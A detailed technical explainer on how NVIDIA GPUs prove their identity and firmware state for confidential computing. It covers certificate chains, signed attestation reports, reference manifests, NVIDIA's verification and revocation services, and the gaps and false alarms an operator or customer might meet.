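The clearest account is NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026), which covers the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack. Each tray contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that holds a key for signing attestations. NVIDIA's root authority certifies an authority for TPM identities, which certifies several provisioning authorities at each manufacturing site. These provisioning authorities certify the keys of individual trays. The levels correspond closely to the root, model, provisioner and device identity certificates of an H100.

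If GPU production follows the same pattern, factory equipment sends each new GPU's public DIK to a provisioner authority, which signs an identity certificate. The equipment then stores the certificate with the GPU. The owner has no part in this and receives a GPU that can already prove its identity.

The public DIK is only a point on a curve, so the provisioner authority cannot tell from it whether the private key is in the fuses of a new H100 or in a file on somebody's computer. It has to rely on the factory's controls. A TPM allows a further check because its manufacturer has already certified a second key inside it, which can decrypt messages but not sign them. In the usual procedure, the certificate authority encrypts a challenge so that only the TPM with both keys can recover it. NVIDIA says the second key is used to prove ownership of the TPM. The H100's five certificates include no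 endorsement from another company, and NVIDIA's public account of the GPU does not mention a comparable test.

The tiers exist because certificate authorities at different levels have different workloads. A provisioner authority has to sign a certificate for every device on a production line, so its key must be available whenever the factory is working. The root authority signs only when NVIDIA sets up a new authority below it, so it can stay offline the rest of the time. The tiers also limit the damage if someone steals a provisioner's key, because NVIDIA could revoke that provisioner's certificate without revoking the others. But this would also invalidate the chain of every genuine GPU the provisioner had certified, and the owners would need replacement certificates.

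### How the chains differ between products

The number of certificates varies from one NVIDIA product to another:

| Device | Certificates in the chain | What signs the measurements | FWIDs in certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | 5 | AK | At least one, probably in the attestation certificate |
| BlueField-3 | 6 | A key whose certificate the device creates at start-up | 2 |
| ConnectX-8 | 6 | A key whose certificate the device creates at start-up | 2 |
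| ConnectX-7 | 7 | The key in the last certificate of the chain | 3 |
| Switch tray TPM | 4 | A key that NVIDIA certifies during production | None described |

The networking chains have extra levels because each FWID has its own certificate. The switch tray's TPM has a simpler chain because it signs its reports directly with the key NVIDIA certified during production.

The devices also store their certificates differently. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* explains that the three upper certificates are part of the firmware image. NVIDIA adds the device's own certificate during manufacturing and stores it in write-protected memory. The two start-up certificates exist only in temporary memory. A ConnectX-8 can therefore send a verifier the whole chain, whereas the H100 supplies only the last two and depends on the driver for the rest.

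Given these differences, a Blackwell GPU may not have the same chain as an H100. NVIDIA changed the number of certificates between the ConnectX-7 and the ConnectX-8, successive generations of one product line. The troubleshooting guide requires five certificates without exceptions for particular GPUs, but in its errors section it lists only Ampere and Hopper as recognized architectures, so the rule may predate Blackwell support.

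The closest published evidence for the Blackwell generation is about its switches. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the GB200 NVL system, which combines Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA CPUs. The security chips on its switch tray sign measurements with ECDSA on P-384 and hash with SHA-384, and each identity key has a certificate chain that leads to an NVIDIA authority. A B200's chain very likely has the same general form, with a root, intermediate authorities, a factory-issued identity certificate and an AK, but the exact number of certificates and their names are uncertain.

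### What NVIDIA's identity service publishes

NVIDIA Device Identity Services (NDIS) is the company's public-key infrastructure for its devices, covering the certificate authorities and the services that support them. Its public website provides root certificates for the BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7, certificates for checking signed files of expected measurements, public keys, certificate policies, and guidance on using the certificates. Visitors can also report problems there.

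Another page on the site shows what a set of real NVIDIA device authorities looks like. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists the authorities for "VR NVL" switch trays, where "VR" presumably stands for Vera Rubin:

| Level | Published names |
|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA Platform Identity CA |
| Product authority | NVIDIA VR NVL Switch Tray Identity |
| Provisioning authorities | VR NVL Switch Tray Platform Identity ICA01, ICA02, ICA10 and ICA17 |

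"CA" stands for certificate authority and "ICA" for intermediate certificate authority. The four numbered authorities fit the pattern of several provisioning authorities under one product authority, but NVIDIA doesn't explain the numbers or say which factory uses which.

The page gives each certificate's SHA-256 fingerprint, a hash of the whole file. A customer who received the root certificate with some software can hash that copy and compare the result with the published fingerprint. If the two differ, the copy is not the certificate NVIDIA published. This check is useful only if the software's supplier does not control the route by which the customer reaches the website.

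The clinic could use such a fingerprint as a second way to check verifier_device_root.pem, but the site's front page offers root certificates for the BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7, not for GPUs, and its page of fingerprints covers switch trays. The clinic can instead compare copies of the GPU root certificate from separate downloads of NVIDIA's attestation software. NVIDIA distributes its current toolkit as both ready-made packages and open source code. Matching copies would not prove the certificate is right, but an attacker would have to tamper with both to fool the clinic.

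### What a valid chain proves

Anyone who rents an H100 can copy its five certificates and send them to someone else, so the chain alone does not show that the sender has the GPU. Showing that also requires the AK's signature on a report that includes the clinic's nonce. Together, the chain and the signature are good evidence that NVIDIA certified a particular GPU and that the GPU's key is in use now, provided that NVIDIA's authorities certified only real GPUs and nobody has stolen the GPU's keys.

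The certificates are not evidence that the GPU has good firmware or safe settings. NVIDIA reports the measurement comparison separately from the certificate chain check. A GPU has the same factory-issued identity certificate in full confidential mode as in developer mode, which reopens the performance counters. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists developer mode as a possible cause of mismatched measurements, so the clinic would learn of the problem from that comparison, not from the certificates.

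The chain contains no information about where the GPU is now or who controls the server around it. NVIDIA certifies the device identity key at manufacture, before a cloud operator installs the GPU, and the key stays in the chip when the GPU moves to another server or owner. A dishonest operator can buy a genuine H100, and its certificates will pass every check.

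## The attestation report and the reference values it is checked against

Once the clinic's verifier has checked the certificate chain, it can trust the attestation key (AK) that signs the H100's attestation report. The report contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware, settings and internal state. The verifier compares these with values NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware image the GPU loads from its board at start-up.

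### From the nonce to the signature

The report follows DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2024), an industry standard for how a device authenticates itself, reports measurements and agrees on session keys. NVIDIA's GPU reports use SPDM 1.1.

The verifier generates a 32-byte nonce and requests a report through the NVML library. According to a developer who had read NVIDIA's attestation code and posted in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVML forwards the request to the driver, which requests signed measurements from the GSP, the GPU's control processor. OpenBMC, an open-source project for server-management firmware, lists three inputs for a signed SPDM request: the measurements to include, the nonce, and the slot with the certificate for the signing key.

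The GPU replies with a single message, the attestation report. Gu and colleagues extracted reports from an H100 and found 64 measurement records, a block of "opaque" data and the AK's signature. Each record has an index, a type, a size and a value.

SPDM leaves the contents of the opaque block to the manufacturer, and NVIDIA uses it to identify the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier needs these versions to choose the right reference values, because it cannot determine them from the hashes alone. A false version number would not help an attacker much, because the verifier would compare the measurements with the reference values for a different release, and they would not match.

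To sign the report, the GPU joins the request and its reply end to end, leaving out the signature itself, and hashes the result:

*z* = H(request ‖ reply)

The symbol ‖ means concatenation. The GPU then signs *z* with the AK using ECDSA. Because the request contains the nonce, the signature covers the nonce, the measurements and the version numbers. If an operator alters any of them, or reuses an old signature with a new nonce, the signature no longer matches *z* and the verifier rejects the report.

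In a 2024 version of its published driver code, NVIDIA sets P-384 and SHA-384 as the algorithms for these messages. The code's function for checking the GPU's certificate chain accepts every chain. According to a comment beside it, checking the chain is the verifier's job. The driver can set up an encrypted session with an imitation GPU, so the clinic has to run the verifier before it sends any notes.

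### How the GPU stores its measurements

Malicious firmware that starts late could try to erase evidence of what ran before it. To prevent this, NVIDIA keeps the measurements in dedicated hardware with 64 slots. Several GPU components take measurements, and each slot belongs to one of them. Separate firmware later reads the slots, assembles the report and signs it.

The hardware lets a component extend a slot, which means mixing a new measurement into the old value, but not overwrite it. TPM security chips do this with the following rule, and NVIDIA's hardware probably uses something similar:

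*m*′ = H(*m* ‖ H(*x*))

Here *m* is the old value of the slot, *x* is the new item and *m*′ is the new value. Suppose that a slot starts at zero and that the GPU loads program A and then program B. The slot then contains

H(H(0 ‖ H(A)) ‖ H(B))

If the GPU loads a malicious program X between A and B, the hash of X goes into the slot before X starts. X can extend the slot again, but restoring the expected value would require an input that produces a chosen hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Loading B before A also produces a different final value. The verifier receives only that final value, so it cannot tell from a mismatch which step was wrong.

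NVIDIA lists six kinds of measured data: fixed hardware settings, the VBIOS and other firmware, the state of the hardware after initialization, states that change while the GPU runs, the microcode (small programs for the GPU's internal processors) that the driver loads, and signed opaque data.

NVIDIA's engineers selected registers (small storage cells for settings and status) that matter most to security, and the GPU measures those to show that it has set up confidential mode as intended. In principle it could hash everything, including all its registers, on-chip memory and 80 GB of main memory, but their contents depend on what the GPU has been doing, so NVIDIA would have to predict the hash of every legitimate state. Because the GPU measures selected registers instead, a change elsewhere on the chip may not appear in the report.

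The GPU also records security events, errors and policies its user has chosen. These records have no single correct value, so NVIDIA cannot publish reference values for them, but software in the CVM can use them to confirm that a chosen policy took effect.

### Reference integrity manifests

A reference integrity manifest (RIM) is a file in which NVIDIA lists the measurements it expects for one version of the driver or VBIOS. NVIDIA generates the file when it builds that version, and signs it.

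The clinic's verifier needs two RIMs because NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS versions separately, and a server can combine them in many ways. For example, 10 VBIOS versions and 20 drivers require 30 files, whereas one file per combination would require 200. Not every combination works, and NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported ones and the status of their RIMs.

For Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a RIM is a Software Identification (SWID) tag, an XML text file in a format that the Trusted Computing Group has adapted for this purpose. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* includes a shortened example for a Blackwell chip:

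| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| product | GB100 | The GPU chip |
| colloquialVersion | 590.16 | The driver version |
| index | 0, 1 and so on | The measurement slot |
| active | False | Whether this file supplies the reference value for the slot |
| alternatives | 1 | The number of permitted values |
| Hash0 | All zeros | The first permitted value |
| size | 48 | The length of the value in bytes |

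Forty-eight bytes is 384 bits, the length of a SHA-384 hash. The two entries in the example have hashes of zeros because they are inactive. A driver RIM and a VBIOS RIM can both have an entry for the same slot, but only one should be active. If both are active, the verifier reports a conflict because it would have two sources for one reference value.

NVIDIA signs the RIM file with ECDSA and includes in it four certificates from its separate "Reference Value" chain. Because the chain is separate, someone who stole the key of a factory's certificate authority could not use it to sign a valid RIM.

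Gu and colleagues found that the verifier uses a locally stored root certificate for the RIM, as it does for the device chain. It also confirms that the RIM has the right format, its certificates are still valid, its signature is correct, and its version matches the GPU's.

A driver can therefore stop passing attestation even if nothing on the server has changed. If a certificate in its RIM expires, NVIDIA advises customers to move to a newer version with valid certificates.

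### The RIM service

NVIDIA publishes the manifests through an online file service, which NVIDIA's *Releases* dates to August 23, 2023, a month after early access to confidential computing on the H100 began. The service accepts two main requests. One returns the identifiers of all available RIMs, and the other returns the RIM with a given identifier. The IETF wiki page on the service gives examples from April 2025:

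| RIM for | Identifier | What the parts mean |
|---|---|---|
| H100 driver | NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 | Chip and driver version |
| H100 VBIOS | NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001 | Board and product codes, then VBIOS version |
| ConnectX-7 firmware | NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA | Product, firmware version and part number |

NVIDIA's naming rule for VBIOS files lists only a board number, a product code and a board ID, but the last part of the name in the example is evidently the VBIOS version, 96.00.5E.00.01, without its dots.

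The reply contains the RIM in a text encoding, its format, the date of its last update and a SHA-256 hash. The hash can detect a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the file can also replace the hash. NVIDIA's signature inside the RIM protects the clinic against that attacker. An operator who controls the clinic's network connection can still block the download. The verifier then has nothing to compare the report with and cannot return a pass.

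NVIDIA's attestation software normally downloads the RIMs automatically, but customers can also download them manually. The commands in NVIDIA's guide include a key from a developer account, although the service's March 2025 release notes describe a service key as optional. NVIDIA states in its privacy notice that it collects IP addresses and information about customers' GPUs, including certificates that identify each GPU, to run the attestation service and for security and troubleshooting.

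RIMs for networking devices use a newer format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), an IETF draft for compact binary files rather than XML. In April 2025, the ConnectX-7 network adapter was the only product on the service with CoRIM. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now lists the ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 as well.

The IETF page shows a decoded ConnectX-7 file with five reference values. One appears to be a version number for the firmware configuration, and the other four are SHA-512 hashes. In the CoRIMs for some other server components, NVIDIA leaves out values that differ between devices, such as serial numbers, and a verifier ignores any measurement that has no reference value.

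CoRIMs also have their own signing chain. According to NVIDIA, a root authority certifies an authority for each product, which certifies the key that signs the files. While a GPU's RIM includes its certificates, a CoRIM contains only a link to the signer's certificate and the certificate's hash. The verifier must download the certificate, check it against the hash and then use its public key to check the CoRIM. The IETF page suggests that putting the link so deep inside the file may make the certificate less useful, and recommends including the whole chain in the signature's header.

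### Comparing a report with the manifests

Once the verifier has an authentic report and two authentic RIMs, it compares their values slot by slot. Let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the GPU's value for slot *i*, and let *G<sub>i</sub>* be the set of values that the active RIM entry for that slot permits. The measurements pass if *m<sub>i</sub>* is in *G<sub>i</sub>* for every slot with an active entry.

Here is an invented example with three slots. The hashes are cut to four characters, whereas real ones have 96.

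| Slot | Active entry in | Permitted values | GPU's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | VBIOS RIM | 71c4 | 71c4 | Match |
| 7 | VBIOS RIM | 2e90 or b85d | b85d | Match |
| 12 | Driver RIM | 4fa1 | 9c06 | Mismatch |

Slot 7 has two permitted values. NVIDIA might need two if, for instance, it sold the same board in two hardware configurations. The GPU has the second value, which is equally acceptable.

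Slot 12 does not match, so the whole comparison fails even though the other two slots match. The hashes do not show how serious the difference is. The verifier sets NVIDIA's "measres" result to "fail" and the overall result to false, and it can also list slot 12 with the expected and actual values. The checks of the certificates, the nonce and the signature still succeed, because a genuine GPU signed the report.

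If the operator changed 9c06 to 4fa1 in the report, all three slots would match, but the report's signature would fail verification. If the operator instead added 9c06 to the driver RIM as a permitted value, NVIDIA's signature on the RIM would fail verification.

If the check passes, software in the CVM sets the GPU to a "ready" state, and the GPU then accepts CUDA programs. If the report doesn't match the reference values, NVIDIA advises resetting the GPU, reloading the driver and trying again. If the mismatch remains, NVIDIA advises customers to stop using the device and report the problem to the machine's owner, which for the clinic is the cloud operator it wanted to avoid trusting.

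### Failures that are not attacks

A mismatch shows only that the RIM does not list the value the GPU reported. Some Hopper GPUs failed attestation for this reason after a legitimate repair.

The H100's main memory consists of stacks of HBM3, a fast memory that the GPU accesses through many parallel channels. If diagnostics find a faulty channel, they can permanently disable it by programming fuses, so the GPU keeps working and the owner may not need to return it. But the new fuse settings also change the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA lists five drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, that did not recognize the changed values as valid. In its advisory, NVIDIA says the resulting attestation failures are not a security vulnerability and recommends driver 550.127.05 or later. It does not explain whether the newer driver's RIM permits additional values or whether its firmware measures the fuses differently.

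In the attestation report, a repaired memory channel looks much like tampering because the certificates and signature are valid but at least one hash does not match its reference value. NVIDIA suggests that customers refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm the cause, but the advisory cannot show that a particular GPU has had the repair. Upgrading to driver 550.127.05 is a better test, because if the GPU still fails, the repair does not explain the failure.

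*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (2026), by the developer lripoll96, describes another false alarm, this time on an H100 in a Google Cloud CVM that used Intel's protection technology. Attestation passed whenever the developer had fully stopped and restarted the virtual machine. After reboots on February 19 and March 2, 2026, it failed at index 9, while every other check succeeded. The GPU returned the same wrong hash both times. This points to a repeatable difference in the GPU's state, since random corruption would almost certainly have produced two different hashes.

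Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the mismatch at index 9 as a known issue. It recommends a full stop and restart and says Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix, but does not give the cause. NVIDIA usually advises resetting the GPU, but lripoll96 could not do this because Google does not let customers reset it from inside the virtual machine.

A dishonest operator could also exploit known false alarms by blaming a real attack on a repaired memory channel or a reboot bug. So the clinic should withhold its notes until a report passes, even if it suspects a harmless cause. False alarms will then interrupt its service, but NVIDIA's design never guaranteed availability, and ignoring a true alarm could expose patients' notes.

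### What a passing report leaves out

The developer who traced the path of the request reported on NVIDIA's forum that the GPU still passed its "driver" measurements after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, which they had compiled for another project. Someone replied that these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU also measures its VBIOS and fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself.

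This is a serious gap if the clinic relies on the GPU's report alone. The driver runs in the CVM and negotiates the keys that protect the notes on their way to the GPU, so a malicious driver could give those keys to the operator while the GPU's report still passed verification. The developer concluded that the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver, perhaps with Linux features that check files against known hashes. Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, which lets the virtual machine load only GPU drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. The clinic then needs evidence from the CPU side that Secure Boot was on.

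Outsiders can check the driver much more easily than the firmware. NVIDIA publishes the kernel driver's source code, so the clinic could have an expert read it, compile it and install the result. But the GPU does not measure this code. It measures firmware, which is mostly closed and which NVIDIA distributes as binary files. Without the source code, nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild the firmware to confirm that an expected hash belongs to a program without a back door. The developer also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply did not offer a way. A researcher could compare reports from many H100s with the same versions, but matching values would show only that the GPUs were in the same state.

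It is also hard to learn what each slot covers. The entries in the example RIM have names like "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", and lripoll96 had to ask NVIDIA what index 9 meant. NVIDIA publishes a table that describes each measurement for the ConnectX-9. A similar table for GPUs would help a customer tell a failed memory setting from altered code, though it would not let outsiders rebuild the firmware.

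"Known good" in a GPU report means that the values match what NVIDIA released, not that the release is free of flaws. A GPU with an old, vulnerable driver can pass if it matches the RIM for that driver and NVIDIA still treats that RIM as valid. Google Cloud suggests using the version numbers from attestation to look for known vulnerabilities. The clinic could set minimum driver and VBIOS versions and refuse any GPU below either one, even if the verifier returns a pass.

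None of NVIDIA's six kinds of measured data identifies the AI model or the application that uses the GPU. The operator could replace the clinic's model with a cheaper one, or add a program to the CVM that copies every note to a log, without changing the GPU's firmware or settings. To detect either change, the clinic needs measurements of the software in the CVM, which the GPU cannot supply.

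## NVIDIA's verification and revocation services

The clinic can check its H100's certificates, report and measurements itself, or send them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed result. Either way, it normally depends on NVIDIA's online services to get reference values and to find out whether any certificates have been revoked.

### From evidence to signed token

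NVIDIA made NRAS generally available on July 29, 2023, for the H100. According to NVIDIA's release notes, it added Blackwell support in January 2025. A check has these steps:

1. The clinic generates a nonce, and software in its CVM collects the GPU's report and certificate chain.
2. The software sends NRAS the name of the GPU's architecture, the nonce, the certificate chain, and the SPDM request and reply. One request can cover several GPUs.
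3. NRAS checks that the nonce matches, that the chain leads to NVIDIA's root, that the firmware identifiers match and that the attestation key (AK) signed the report.
4. NRAS asks NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates.
5. NRAS reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the two matching reference integrity manifests (RIMs), verifies them and compares the measurements.
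6. NRAS puts the results in a token, signs it and returns it.
7. The clinic checks the token's signature and nonce, then decides whether the results are good enough.

Most of steps 3 to 5 can be inferred from NVIDIA's list of error codes, but the list doesn't show the order in which NRAS does them. If NRAS can't process the evidence, it returns an error code and an empty claim.

The token is an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for signed statements, called claims, about a device. For a server with several GPUs, NRAS returns an overall token and a separate set of claims for each GPU. The overall token contains a hash of each set, so an operator cannot replace one GPU's claims with another's without causing a mismatch.

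Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a server with B200 GPUs in its guide to Intel Trust Authority, the company's own online verifier. The main claims in it are these:

| Claim | Meaning | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | Whether the attestation as a whole succeeded | true |
| eat_nonce | The nonce for this check | 64 hexadecimal digits |
| hwmodel | The GPU chip | GB100 |
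| ueid | An identifier for this one GPU | A 48-digit number |
| measres | Whether the measurements match the RIMs | success |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on | true |
| dbgstat | Whether debugging is possible | disabled |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | The driver version | 590.48.01 |
| x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status | The revocation service's answer for the GPU's chain | good |
| x-nvidia-cert-expiration-date | When the GPU's chain expires | December 31, 9999 |

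The last date is the usual way to indicate that a certificate never expires. The RIM certificates in the same sample expire in late 2027. If real B200s have the same dates as the sample, the certificate for a stolen GPU key will never expire, and NVIDIA can stop the key's use only through revocation.

The clinic can still reject a GPU that has a valid token. NVIDIA's software can apply a policy, a short program that accepts or rejects the claims. The sample policy in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off, but sets no minimum driver version. A clinic that wants to refuse old drivers has to add that rule itself.

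NVIDIA says that NRAS runs in a "secure, attested enclave", a protected cloud environment that can prove what software it is running. Two of the error codes refer to an enclave, and one mentions a "Nitro Attestation Document", which suggests that NRAS uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. An enclave should make it harder for a cloud administrator to change the verifier, but the clinic benefits fully only if it can check the enclave's proof. NVIDIA's introduction to NRAS does not explain how to check it. In August 2024 NVIDIA deprecated an NRAS interface called "attestation-docs", but the release notes don't describe what it provided.

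### Choosing where to run the verifier

NVIDIA offers two alternatives to NRAS. The local verifier is a program that customers run themselves. Trust Outpost is software that lets organizations cache NVIDIA's RIMs and revocation responses on their own premises. Access to Trust Outpost requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* states that customers can get the software as a ready-made container or as source code, but still need a service key to connect it to NVIDIA.

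All three arrangements rely on NVIDIA's root certificates for GPUs and RIMs, and on the keys with which NVIDIA signs revocation answers. They differ in what else the clinic must trust:

| Arrangement | Where the checks run | What still comes from NVIDIA | What else the clinic must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | NVIDIA's cloud service | The result itself, and the RIMs and revocation answers behind it | The key that signs NRAS tokens |
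| Local verifier | The CVM or another computer of the clinic's choice | The software, root certificates, RIMs and revocation answers | No extra signing key, but the computer must be secure |
| Trust Outpost | The customer's premises | The same items as for the local verifier, with RIMs and revocation answers coming through the cache | No extra signing key if the cache keeps NVIDIA's signatures, but its operator must keep it current |

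Anyone who stole the token-signing key could sign a passing result for a computer with no NVIDIA GPU. To pass a local verifier's check, they would instead need the key of a genuine GPU or of one of NVIDIA's certificate authorities.

NVIDIA's *POC to Production* (2026) nevertheless labels NRAS "Most Secure" in its table of contents. *Integration Options* rates NRAS's security as "Highest" and that of the other two as "High". *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* explains only that NRAS uses NVIDIA's cloud services for "comprehensive verification". This is a weak reason, because the local verifier uses the same reference values and revocation service. NVIDIA's current list of claims also applies to both.

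A better argument for the label is that an attacker who has broken into the CVM can make a verifier running there always return a pass, but can't alter NRAS. NRAS also gets NVIDIA's updates automatically, while a clinic that installs the local verifier and forgets to update it may miss a correction.

But the clinic could run the local verifier on a computer in its office. NVIDIA's command-line tool can collect evidence in the CVM and save it to a file, and a copy of the tool elsewhere can check that file if the clinic supplies the right nonce. This puts the verifier out of the attacker's reach without adding a token-signing key. NRAS is therefore safer than an unchecked verifier in the CVM, but probably not safer than a well-maintained one in the clinic's office. NVIDIA's command-line tool uses the local verifier by default.

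The local verifier also depends on the network more than its name suggests. In its table, *Integration Options* rates the verifier's network dependency as "Medium", but also claims "zero network dependencies after setup" and recommends it for air-gapped systems, which have no outside connection. The verifier can use RIM files that the clinic has already downloaded, but it also needs revocation answers, which expire.

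Trust Outpost reduces this dependence but does not remove it. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* listed Trust Outpost's network dependency as "None" in October 2025, and the current version lists it as "Low". The new rating is more plausible, since a cache with no connection to NVIDIA would never receive updates about revoked certificates.

### Other companies' verifiers

By default, customers who use Intel Trust Authority still rely on NVIDIA to judge its own hardware. Intel checks only the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It verifies the certificate for the token that NRAS returns, then includes NVIDIA's results in a token that Intel signs.

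This also makes Intel's service depend on NVIDIA's. If NRAS is unavailable or too slow, Intel returns an error and no token, even if nothing is wrong with the CPU. A long delay can also cause the nonce to expire, and Intel advises customers to have their software retry.

Intel now has an optional local verifier for GPU evidence, which removes the call to NRAS but still gets RIMs and revocation status from NVIDIA. Intel says the verifier's error handling does not yet match that of NRAS.

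Red Hat's build of Trustee, a program that checks evidence before it releases secrets to a protected application, works similarly. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* describes Trustee as a proxy between the application and NRAS, so the application needs no direct internet access. Red Hat offers GPU attestation only as a preview and does not recommend it for production. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to protected containers, also describes NRAS as Trustee's default for GPU evidence.

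Red Hat describes a second, more independent mode, in which Trustee needs no connection to NVIDIA and the administrator enters the expected GPU hashes by hand. But in practice, those hashes come from NVIDIA's RIMs or from a GPU the administrator already trusts. Without a connection, Trustee also can't check whether NVIDIA has revoked a GPU. Red Hat does not support this mode in version 1.12 of its sandboxed containers product.

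Smaller developers also use NRAS, as Intel and Red Hat do. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces a Go library that collects evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and verifies it through NRAS. Google's attestation tokens can also include claims about NVIDIA GPUs, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*.

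An independent verifier would still be useful, because its developers could catch mistakes in NVIDIA's checking code and the clinic would not need to trust the token-signing key. But the developers could not check whether NVIDIA's reference values describe good firmware, since only NVIDIA has the source code.

### How NVIDIA revokes a certificate

A certificate's signature remains valid even after someone steals the key it certifies, so the verifier also needs to check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It does this through a standard protocol, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). NVIDIA's OCSP service opened on the same day as NRAS and, according to NVIDIA, has covered both H100 and RIM certificates from the start.

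The verifier identifies the certificate by its serial number and by hashes of the issuer's name and key. NVIDIA signs its answer, which contains one of three results:

| Answer | Meaning | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate | Continue with the other checks |
| Revoked | NVIDIA has withdrawn the certificate | Reject the GPU or the RIM |
| Unknown | The service does not recognize the certificate | Treat the check as failed |

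A "good" status does not rule out a stolen key, because NVIDIA can revoke a certificate only after it learns of the theft, and nothing limits how long that might take.

NRAS has error codes for revoked and unknown certificates, and another for a failure to reach the OCSP service. If an operator blocks the connection to that service, NRAS should therefore return an error rather than a pass. In its troubleshooting guide, NVIDIA advises customers to stop using the device or software and get a replacement if part of a GPU's certificate chain has been revoked. Neither that guide nor the OCSP release notes include a case of NVIDIA revoking a GPU's certificate.

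NVIDIA can also use revocation to withdraw a driver. If it revokes the RIM certificate for a vulnerable driver, GPUs running that driver will start to fail attestation everywhere, although their own certificates remain valid. NVIDIA tells customers to change driver versions when this happens.

A stolen AK is harder to withdraw because the GPU signs the AK's certificate itself, and NVIDIA describes OCSP as a service for certificates that NVIDIA issued. NVIDIA would probably have to revoke the GPU's identity certificate instead. That would also stop the genuine GPU from passing attestation, even after a firmware update had given it a new AK.

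#### Certificate hold

Most revocations are permanent, but the certificate standard also has a temporary kind called "certificate hold". NVIDIA gives some customers pre-release drivers for testing, and it uses a hold to mark the RIMs for those drivers.

Until December 2024, NRAS passed GPUs with these drivers by default. Since then, whoever sends the evidence has had to opt in by adding a special header to the request. NVIDIA's local tools have a similar option, also off by default.

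NVIDIA includes a warning claim in the NRAS token when a certificate is on hold. If the clinic's cloud operator requests the token, the clinic should check for this claim, because the operator could opt in to accepting on-hold certificates without telling the clinic. A clinic that reads only the overall result might accept a pre-release driver without noticing.

#### Forged and replayed answers

NVIDIA publishes a sample command for querying its OCSP service with OpenSSL, a cryptography program. Two of the command's options make it unsuitable as a security check. One of them, "-noverify", stops OpenSSL from checking the signature on the response, so an operator who controls the clinic's network could replace "revoked" with "good" and the command would accept it.

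The other option, "-no_nonce", leaves out the nonce, so an operator could replay a genuine "good" answer after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate.

These options are in a demonstration command, but NVIDIA's verifiers have proper checks. Their results include separate claims for whether the OCSP response's signature is valid and whether its nonce matches. NVIDIA's Python software lets customers turn the nonce off, according to its documentation on Socket, a website about software packages. A clinic with a strict policy should require both claims to be true.

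The key that signed the sample answer belongs to the GH100 certificate described earlier. NVIDIA marked that certificate "OCSP No Check", which means that verifiers need not check whether NVIDIA has revoked it. This avoids an endless chain of revocation checks, but anyone who stole the key could sign false "good" answers until the certificate expired, up to three years after NVIDIA issued it.

### How long a revoked GPU could still pass

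NVIDIA signed the sample answer at 05:56:09 on September 11, 2024, and listed the next update for exactly 24 hours later. A verifier may reuse the answer until then. The sample is for a certificate in the RIM chain. NVIDIA may use a different period for GPUs, but one day is the best published guide.

Caching saves time and keeps attestation working through a short outage. Customers can set a time limit for the cache in NVIDIA's software. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the software keeps each answer until that limit or the answer's next-update time, whichever comes first.

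Suppose NVIDIA revokes an H100's certificate just after signing a "good" answer for it, and that the OCSP service starts answering "revoked" at once. How long the GPU can still pass new checks depends on the clinic's settings:

| How the clinic checks revocation | Longest time a revoked GPU can pass |
|---|---|
| It requests a fresh answer with a nonce every time | It fails the next check |
| It caches fresh answers for one hour | 1 hour |
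| It sets the cache limit to a week | 24 hours, because the answer expires first |
| It uses no nonce, and the operator replays an old answer | 24 hours |
| It does not check the answer's signature | No limit |

The 24-hour limits also depend on the verifier's clock. If the operator can set that clock back, an expired answer will look current unless the verifier uses a nonce.

The clinic may also go on using a GPU for some time after it passes. Let *V* be the period for which an OCSP answer is valid, *T* the cache's time limit, and *S* the time between one attestation and the next. In the worst case, the clinic relies on a revoked GPU for

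min(*T*, *V*) + *S*

With weekly attestation, this comes to seven days and one hour if the cache keeps answers for one hour, or eight days if it keeps them for the full 24 hours. Attesting more often would help this clinic much more than shortening its cache.

NRAS may add a delay of its own. A February 2025 release included fixes for "regular cache invalidation", so NRAS evidently caches some data. The release notes do not specify which data it caches or for how long, and customers can't change the setting.

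### Access, licences and availability

For the first two years, anyone could use NVIDIA's attestation services without an account. NVIDIA then announced that from August 15, 2025, NRAS, OCSP and the RIM service would require API keys, which are codes that identify the customer making a request. But in the same notice, NVIDIA said it would rate-limit requests without valid keys, which implied that it would still answer them.

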